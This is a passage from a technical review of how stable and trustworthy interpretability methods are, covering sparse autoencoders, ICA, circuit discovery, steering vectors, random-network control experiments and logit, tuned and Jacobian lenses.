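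To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The new SAE's 2,304 features broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so many large-dictionary features may be more than combinations of smaller ones. The results come mainly from GPT-2, but they do show that a dictionary's size affects how detailed its features are.

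### The wrong sparsity level can reward the wrong features

An L0 that is too low can make an incorrect dictionary fit better than the true one. Suppose the true features are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. An SAE that has two features but can activate only one at a time loses half of (1, 1) if it uses the true directions, so its average squared error is 0.33. If it keeps A but tilts the other direction to (0.53, 0.85), the error falls to 0.13. Keeping B and tilting A gives the same error, so which of these two incorrect dictionaries the SAE learns can depend on the seed.

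*Sparse but Wrong* reports the same effect at a larger scale, with 50 true features and an average of 11 active. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while one that used the true directions had an error of 4.88. The trained features contained parts of other features that tended to occur with them, and negative parts of features that tended not to. In a smaller test, an SAE that started from the true directions moved away from them when its L0 was 1.8 instead of the correct 2.

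The L0 at which training starts also matters, even when training ends at the correct value. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to the correct 11 gave the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong, apparently because training was stuck in a local minimum.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs detected concepts best at an L0 of about 200, whereas many public SAEs use less than 100. This is only indirect evidence that their L0 is too low, since the correct L0 of a language model is unknown and may differ between features. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that on GPT-2 the share of unstable TopK features rose from 5% with 32 features active to 12% with 80, so choosing the setting with the best agreement between seeds could favour an L0 that is too low.

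### Training text changes the target

Changing the seed alters the course of training but not the loss being minimized. Changing the training text alters the loss too, because concepts become more or less common and occur together in different combinations. In the labrador example, if labradors were the only dogs in the texts, the loss would not favor separating "labrador" from "dog".

Dorrell checked the condition on pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations on English web text. Among about 3,700 frequently active features, no pair violated it on similar text or on English Wikipedia, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature that responded to islands and beaches in the training text responded to nested indentation in code, where it was active only when a more general indentation feature was. An SAE that suits its training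 text can therefore be a poor dictionary for the same model's activations on other text.

Text from outside sources may also be unlike anything the language model would produce. Cho and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on text generated by the model and reported better agreement across seeds, though agreement may have improved partly because generated text is less varied.

### What ICA guarantees

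ICA has a uniqueness theorem, but SAEs for language models have none that researchers can check. The ICA theorem assumes that activations are x = As, where A is a fixed matrix and s holds the hidden sources. If the sources are statistically independent, at most one is Gaussian, there are no more sources than dimensions, and the columns of A are linearly independent, then the data determine the sources up to sign, order and scale. The data can't determine these three because we can flip, reorder or rescale the sources and adjust the columns of A to compensate, which leaves x unchanged.

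The limit on Gaussian sources has the same explanation as the circle. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no rotation fits the data better than another. Two sources that are each usually zero form a cross whose arms lie along the sources' directions.

Language models probably violate several of these assumptions. If superposition is widespread, there are more concepts than dimensions. Concepts are not independent, since a text about labradors is also about dogs. Curved representations don't fit a fixed matrix A in which each source has one direction. The Gaussian condition may be the least troublesome, because a concept absent from most tokens has a distribution far from a bell curve. When the assumptions fail, ICA may still return the same directions every time, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are the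 ones the model uses.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would apply only with unlimited data and a perfect search. FastICA can stop at a local optimum or, as Liu and Han found, fail to converge. In a sample of a million activations like theirs, a concept present on one token in 100,000 would appear only about ten times. That count would typically vary by about three between samples by chance, so the estimated direction could change noticeably even with the same starting point.

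## Resampling the data and changing the settings of training-free methods

Attribution patching involves no random step, but the circuits it finds can still change when a researcher collects other prompts or averages the scores differently. Méloux and colleagues measured by how much, using GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They chose three standard tasks:

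- Indirect object identification (IOI): continue "Then, Anna and Ben went to the store. Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna".
- Subject–verb agreement (SVA): choose the singular or plural verb.
- Greater-Than: continue "The war lasted from the year 1342 to the year 13" with a number above 42.

### One connection across many prompts

On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues first patched every connection exactly, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact patching has no approximation error, so this variation arises because the same connection matters more on some prompts than on others. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

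Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation, but the rest can still change which connections near the cut-off are included. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and each effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs equals its mean. With 100 prompt pairs, each average has a standard error of about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will have the larger measured average about 36% of the time with 100 pairs and about 13% of the time with 1,000. If the circuit can include only one of the two, it will then include the weaker one.

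### How much the circuits overlap

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 12, they have 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different connections in total. Their Jaccard index is therefore 12/28, or 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its connections with the other. In general, two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their connections have an index of s/(2 − s).

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how circuits vary with the sample. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. Each resampled dataset typically lacks about 37% of the original prompts and contains others more than once. They found a circuit for each dataset with EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps, and compared the circuits in pairs. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing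 about 72% of connections. It was 0.790 when they generated new datasets instead and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks and models. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
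|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested | 0.80 |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested | 0.75 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested | 0.08 |

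GPT-2 small's perfect score on SVA is less impressive because EAP-IG's circuits for that task had only one connection. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. Some of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. Llama's IOI circuits gave a different answer from the model on about two thirds of prompts, so few researchers would have reported them. The Greater-Than results are more worrying because those circuits agreed with the model on 79% of prompts, but their average overlap was only 0.42 for one Llama model and 0.33 for the other.

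New datasets also gave more stable circuits than bootstrap resamples, which is odd because, in theory, averages over bootstrap resamples should vary about as much as averages over fresh datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But for Llama on IOI, the circuit error also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 between the two tests, so the datasets or the circuits probably differed in some other way too.

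### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed, found circuits under seven combinations of settings, and compared each with a median circuit. On Greater-Than with Llama Instruct, the median circuit had 28 connections and came from summing scores across prompts and replacing excluded activations with their mean. When they instead took the median score and replaced excluded activations with values from the corrupted prompt, the circuit had 10 connections and an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. The two circuits had almost equal errors, 0.19 and 0.20.

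An index of 0.086 for circuits of 10 and 28 connections means that they share three connections, since 3/(10 + 28 − 3) = 0.086. The Jaccard index treats a difference in size as disagreement, so even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 connections of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. The same experiments gave an even lower index, 0.016, for Llama on IOI, where the circuits had 7 and 448 connections. The larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, since 7/448 = 0.016. A low index can therefore mean that two methods found different mechanisms, or that they found the same mechanism but included different numbers of connections.

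When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in at least one of 330 circuits. About half of those 464 appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, while the most common one appeared in 92%. There may be a stable core of connections, with others that vary from circuit to circuit. The index can't show this because it gives every connection equal weight.

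Some settings change what a method measures as well as its results. When researchers corrupt prompts with random noise, the strength of the noise determines whether they find the components that respond to small disturbances or to large ones. The circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, so a circuit found at one strength may not hold at another.

### A steadier estimate of each connection

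Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) respond to some of these findings in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, where they separate three kinds of variance: circuits change when researchers resample the data, they change when researchers rephrase the prompts, and a single circuit reproduces the model's behaviour much better on some prompts than on others. They think a better estimator can reduce the variance from resampling.

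Their estimator, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), changes how EAP-IG combines gradients. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. Let aₖ be an activation after k steps, and gₖ the slope of the output with respect to that activation at the same point. For k from 0 to K − 1, the scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σ gₖ

CEAP: Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. EAP-IG therefore ranks this activation above another that has a larger true effect of 1.

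Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks components in the same order as exact patching when the output is a sum of separate branches. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers mix the branches, so the proof doesn't extend to a whole transformer.

They tested CEAP on two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of Pythia, using the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. But four samples are far fewer than 100. The test also handled each prompt template separately. In a mixed dataset, a random sample can include more of one template than another, which adds a source of instability that this test excluded. A better estimator can only reduce the error in estimating each effect, so the variation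 that exact patching revealed would remain.

### Rephrased prompts

Wu and colleagues are much less optimistic about rephrasing. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For GPT-2 small on SVA, the circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to different templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Since there is no limit to the number of templates, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

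This matters for anyone who wants to use a circuit to control a model. In one example, GPT-2 small gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and a circuit found on that prompt gave it 0.07 more. A circuit found on a prompt with a different structure gave the wrong form 0.22 more. Each circuit had more than 700 connections, and their Jaccard index was 0.13. Wu and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

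The two papers seem to disagree about rephrasing. Wu and colleagues treat it as the hardest kind of variance to remove, but paraphrased prompts gave the most stable circuits in Méloux and colleagues' averages. Several differences could explain this. Méloux and colleagues' average of 0.799 comes from comparing circuits that each summarise a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts. The average also leaves out SVA, where Wu and colleagues found an especially clear split. Their SVA templates are hardly paraphrases, since "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" differ in grammatical structure as well as wording. But their IOI templates are closer to ordinary paraphrases and also produced different circuits, so differing definitions of rephrasing don't fully explain the disagreement.

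Wu and colleagues also checked whether the weight-sparse transformers of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, which have much smaller circuits, use the same circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of similar quality. On a second coding task, both averages were 0.39. Making the models even sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore only reflect the sparser models reusing the same few components across tasks.

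### Why a circuit can score badly on one prompt

The third kind of variance is in the score researchers give a circuit. Let Q be the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and Q′ the change when only the circuit responds to the new prompt. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as |1 − Q′/Q|, so zero is a perfect score. For one SVA prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 in a circuit with 31 connections and around 80 in a larger one.

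Such extreme values mostly come from dividing by a small Q. If Q is 0.01 and Q′ is 0.06, unfaithfulness is 5. If Q is 0.50 and Q′ is 0.40, unfaithfulness is 0.2, although the gap between circuit and model is twice as large. In the researchers' data, prompts with a small Q tended to have worse unfaithfulness but smaller actual gaps, so they call most of the variance between single prompts benign.

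They recommend adding up Q and Q′ over all prompts before dividing. In the example, this gives |1 − 0.46/0.51|, or about 0.10, instead of an average of 2.6. But errors in opposite directions then partly cancel, as they do here.

"Benign" describes only this score, which measures how well the finished circuit performs. The finding that a connection's exact effect varies from prompt to prompt concerns what goes into the circuit, so the two papers are compatible on that point. Both recommend checking circuits on more than one set of prompts.

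### A minimum standard for stability

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, a threshold they describe as tentative. Two circuits of 20 connections each have an index of 0.82 (18/22) if they share 18 connections and 0.74 if they share 17, so the threshold allows them to differ by about two connections each. In their experiments, only the one-connection circuits passed.

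The standard is useful mainly because it makes researchers report how much their circuits vary. A circuit can pass it and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that a method that always picked the same connections, whatever the task, would get a perfect score. Very large circuits also overlap more by chance. A bootstrap can't reveal a problem that every prompt shares. If all the prompts use one template, every resample will too, and the circuit may look stable until someone changes the template.

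The threshold also doesn't allow a direct comparison with SAEs. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, two SAEs shared 42% of their features, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.27. That figure reflects a change of seed with the data held fixed, whereas the circuit figures reflect a change of data with no seed involved.

### When ICA converges

ICA can fail to converge, leaving no usable results to compare. Liu and Han fitted it to the 12 layers of GPT-2 small with different amounts of data. The table shows how many layers they could accept under the strict rule, which requires every direction to converge, and how many they could accept when they scaled the activations and fell back on a 95% threshold.

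| Activations per layer | Standard fitting | Scaled activations, strict rule | Scaled activations, 95% rule as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 10,000 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| 100,000 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

With one million activations, the full procedure accepts 10 layers instead of 2. Scaling adds six of the eight extra layers. Relaxing the rule adds the other two by letting up to 38 of a layer's 768 directions keep moving. Liu and Han avoid using these moving directions for claims that depend on convergence.

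More data did not reliably help. With standard fitting, seven layers were accepted using 100,000 activations but only two using a million. With scaling, 1,000 activations did better than 10,000. This may not be a reason to prefer small samples, because 1,000 points are very few for estimating up to 768 directions, and a fit can settle quickly on patterns that a new sample wouldn't contain.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee reproducibility, because the directions can stop moving in one run while another run may stop at different ones. Liu and Han sampled their activations with a single fixed seed and do not report refitting ICA from different starting rotations. Their results show that ICA can be made to converge on most layers, but not how sensitive it is to the seed on language-model activations.

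### Directions that depend on the prompts

The difference of means has no starting rotation and no cut-off for choosing components, so small changes in the data should change it only slightly. Suppose each pair of prompts gives the same underlying shift plus independent noise twice as long as the shift. The directions computed from two separate samples of n pairs then have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 4/n), which is 0.56 for 5 pairs, 0.93 for 50 and 0.98 for 250.

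Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, but with 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99.

But using more examples doesn't remove the influence of the prompt format. Braun and colleagues wrote the same examples in seven formats that differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Directions from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Each format adds its own consistent shift to the activations, so averaging over more prompts in that format estimates the shift more precisely instead of cancelling it.

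Even so, the seven formats steered the model about equally well on average, so directions that barely agree can evidently have similar effects on behaviour. In every format, steering also pushed a substantial share of test prompts the wrong way, about a third overall. The results depended more on the behaviour being steered than on the format. Steering worked better for behaviours where the individual pairs gave similar differences, which suggests checking that agreement before relying on the average.

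The source of the questions can matter too. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions for the same cue built from different question sets. On Gemma 3 12B, the cosine similarities between most of them were 0.72 to 0.91, although one of these directions came from pooled data, so some agreement is likely. A direction from another question set matched none of them, but it also came from a much earlier layer, so the questions may not be the cause. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the cosine similarities were 0.30 to 0.64 and steering had no effect, so moderate agreement does not guarantee a useful direction.

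A low cosine can also result from how researchers set up the contrast. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds directions toward a target word such as "bank" from source words such as "treasury" and "lender", and the directions for one target had cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. If the vectors for a target t and two sources s₁ and s₂ have equal length and are at right angles to each other, t − s₁ and t − s₂ have a cosine of 0.5 even without noise, because they move away from different words. The method averages over several sources, which reduces the influence of any single one.

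These results are a reason to report the choice of prompts along with the direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, all in one template, and includes a check that recomputes the differences and compares their average with the stored direction. This check can catch a mistake in extracting or storing the direction. Researchers would have to repeat the calculation with other prompts to find out how much the direction depends on those pairs or on the template.

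## Control experiments with random networks and random dictionaries

Repeating an analysis with new prompts or a new seed can show that a result is unstable, but a method can also give stable results when there is nothing to find. Researchers test for this with a negative control, in which they run the same method on something that lacks what they are looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the control results look just as good, the original results aren't evidence that the network learned anything.

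### Saliency maps in 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) is an influential early example from image classification. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision. The usual methods need no additional training because they compute the map from the classifier's own gradients. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random values in one test and randomised its training labels in another. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not depend on the weights or the labels.

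The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both methods as essentially edge detectors. They trace the outline of a bird whether or not the classifier can recognise birds, and people looking at the map mistake the outline for an explanation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) recounts that other researchers criticized the test, arguing that its outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when they combined several objects in one picture, so that a good map and a bad one would look clearly different. Researchers still use the original check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its saliency maps changed a great deal once the weights were random.

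### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared three kinds of model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- random models, which had either their original weights from before training or new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
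- a scrambled control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

Their main measure was an automated interpretability score, similar to the one Paulo and Belrose used. A language model describes each feature, then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples are the ones that activate it. As before, random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

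In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scrambled control stayed near 0.5. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on two measures of reconstruction, explained variance and the cosine between an activation and its reconstruction. The random versions did score lower on interpretability in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as models grew. The lower scores in the smallest model fit with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

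The interpretability score was also similar for good and bad SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs with small dictionaries and only four active features. These explained clearly less variance than the larger SAEs but scored about the same on interpretability.

What did separate trained from random models was how many different tokens a feature responds to. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t in its strongest examples, its entropy is

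H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise.

One feature from the middle of an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A description that just names the word would predict very well when this feature responds, so the feature can get a high score even though the network has only passed along the identity of the input token.

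The scrambled control had high entropy throughout because its features responded to unrelated tokens that no description could cover, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still fitted their descriptions. For example, one feature in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to phrases about economic development.

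### Dictionaries with a frozen half

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the dictionary instead of the language model. The activations came from trained models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers restricted what the SAE could learn in three ways:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
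- Frozen encoder: random encoder vectors fix what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features at layer 12, averaged over three seeds. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature or the best five; random guessing scores 0.5. Editing tests whether swapping some of the features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" causes the model to place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language people speak there. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving everything else unchanged.

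| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. About 30% of features scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder.

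The paper reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this comparison uses the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder came close on probing and did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The results still raise doubts about SAEs, because with one feature the frozen decoder kept 0.19 of the trained SAE's 0.22 advantage over guessing, although its directions were random.

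The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can consist of 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target.

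Results under tighter limits support this reading. As the minimum cosine rose from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.71 to 0.68. With the same kind of random start and no movement allowed, they fell to 0.56. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for editing. Single-feature probing scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 throughout, so probing is a poor test of whether the directions are learned, because with 73,728 features to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

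On one layer of Llama 3 8B, the editing score barely distinguished a working SAE from a broken one. A frozen SAE that explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing still scored 0.49 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.53. This is probably because an edit with no effect scores low for making the intended change but high for leaving everything else alone, and the two average to about 0.5.

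On the same researchers' synthetic data, described earlier, SAEs missed most of the true features when some features were much more common than others, which suggests a more serious problem than weak scores. TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the true features, and the three other types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because on Gemma its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained version.

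### Dead salmon and training-free methods

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) extends the criticism to probes, circuits and other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false positives when there is no real effect.

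Méloux and colleagues reproduced the mistake with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. They correlated the principal components of each layer with whether a film review was positive, and several correlations passed the 5% threshold. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these. It won't remove effects that are much larger than chance but no larger than a random network would give, and for those they propose comparing the real network with B random ones:

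p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, all scoring lower, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

They applied this to linear probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than probes on random versions at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes were given only an average over each text and the gap between the trained and random networks was growing in later layers. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

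A third test probed Pythia 160M for the coordinates of places. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained 38%. The trained layers did better, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. They therefore add geographical information, but much less than one would infer from comparing the probe with guessing.

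Circuits can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by a difference in activations, so even in a random network it will tend to give high scores to components whose activations differ a lot between the two prompts. One of the saliency methods from 2018 similarly multiplied the gradient by the input, and the bird's outline stayed visible with random weights.

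The available control for ICA randomises the directions instead of the network. Activations along ICA's directions were far less bell-shaped than those along the random directions that Liu and Han drew, but ICA searches for this property, so the comparison is little evidence that its directions are meaningful. A random network would be a harder test. A direction that responds only to one rare token has a very high excess kurtosis, and Heap and colleagues' results suggest that random transformers contain many such directions, so ICA would probably find striking components there too.

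Liu and Han's check of their labels is stronger evidence. For each of 127 components with a confident label, a second expert wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that shouldn't. One component, labelled as gaming language, scored 16.4 on a sentence about a tank and some overwhelmed healers, and −0.3 on a sentence with the same structure about a manager and an overwhelmed team. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. This shows that the labels fit, but not that training produced the components. Of the 150 components originally sampled, 54 responded mainly to particular words, as features in random transformers also do.

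### What random weights preserve

A random network can preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z contains a few non-zero strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths the same and just as sparse. An SAE that finds a "trainers" feature in a random transformer has therefore found something real, but it comes from the word in the input and not from training. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks made even structureless data look sparser, so some of the apparent structure may come from the architecture. They leave open whether the input or the architecture matters more in a transformer.

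This reply changes what researchers should conclude from a failed control, but they still need the control. If random networks inherit features from their input, a trained network's high score could also come from the input, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence of learning. What that difference measures depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising all the weights tests for everything that training added, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the test with place names, isolates what the later layers contribute.

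Another reply is that the metric is at fault. Heap and colleagues take this view of their own results, and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. The entropy result supports them, as do the editing scores that fell when the dictionary had less freedom to learn. However, an interpretability score that doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one can't be the main evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. The synthetic results can't be blamed on a weak metric in the same way, because the researchers compared the SAE's features directly with the true ones.

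Some researchers prefer to judge a method by its usefulness. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic, but point out that a practical benchmark also needs a baseline, because without one a method can get credit for information that was already in the input. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

A method that passes a control can still give the wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues give an example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output, and so does a circuit with only B. Both would beat most random networks, but neither is the whole mechanism. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 shows that the circuit with only B is incomplete, because the real output becomes 1 while the circuit still predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions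 will distinguish the candidate circuits.

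## Reading hidden states as words: trained and untrained lenses compared

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a language model into scores over the model's vocabulary, which a researcher can read as a ranked list of words. Some lenses need training and others don't, but they all return the same kind of list, so comparing them helps show what training adds to a method. It is much harder to learn this by comparing an SAE with a patching experiment, because the two produce different things.

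### One formula for three lenses

A language model makes this conversion itself after its last layer. It normalises the residual stream, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The three main lenses do the same with an earlier activation h, but may first multiply it by a matrix M and add a vector c:

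lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Mh + c)).

They differ only in M and c:

- The logit lens leaves h unchanged, so M is the identity matrix I and c is zero.
- The tuned lens learns M and c by gradient descent, separately for each layer, so that its probabilities come close to the model's final ones.
- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, sets c to zero and uses an average derivative for M. This derivative measures how the final residual stream responds to small changes in h.

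The tuned lens therefore needs auxiliary training, while the logit lens fits nothing and the J-lens only takes an average over text.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, works if a layer stores each concept in the same direction as at the output. Suppose the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Mars" and (0, 1) for "valley", and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. For the activation (0, 2), leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives "valley" a score of 2 and "Mars" a score of 0. But the remaining layers turn this activation into (2, 0), which favours "Mars". The derivative of the swap is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying the activation by it before applying W_U gives "Mars". The J-lens is identical to the logit lens when the remaining layers change nothing, because the derivative is then I, as it always is at the last layer.

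Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for such changes. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) recount in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the 2023 work found that the logit lens favoured certain tokens, was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Training a tuned lens minimises the KL divergence

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)),

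where P(v) is the model's final probability for token v and Q(v) is the lens's. If the model gives one word 0.8 and another 0.2, while the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. Nobody has to label any data, because the model supplies the target.

The J-lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A nonlinear model has a different derivative on every prompt, so they average it:

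J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The average includes later positions because an activation can influence a word many tokens later. Averaging over prompts should keep what an activation generally inclines the model to say and remove effects specific to one context.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) also requires no training. It copies an activation into a prompt written to elicit an explanation and uses the model's continuation as the readout.

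### Predicting the output or describing the state

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before the 58% point it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens predicted the answer early, which hid the step that led to it, a failure Gurnee and colleagues call skipping ahead.

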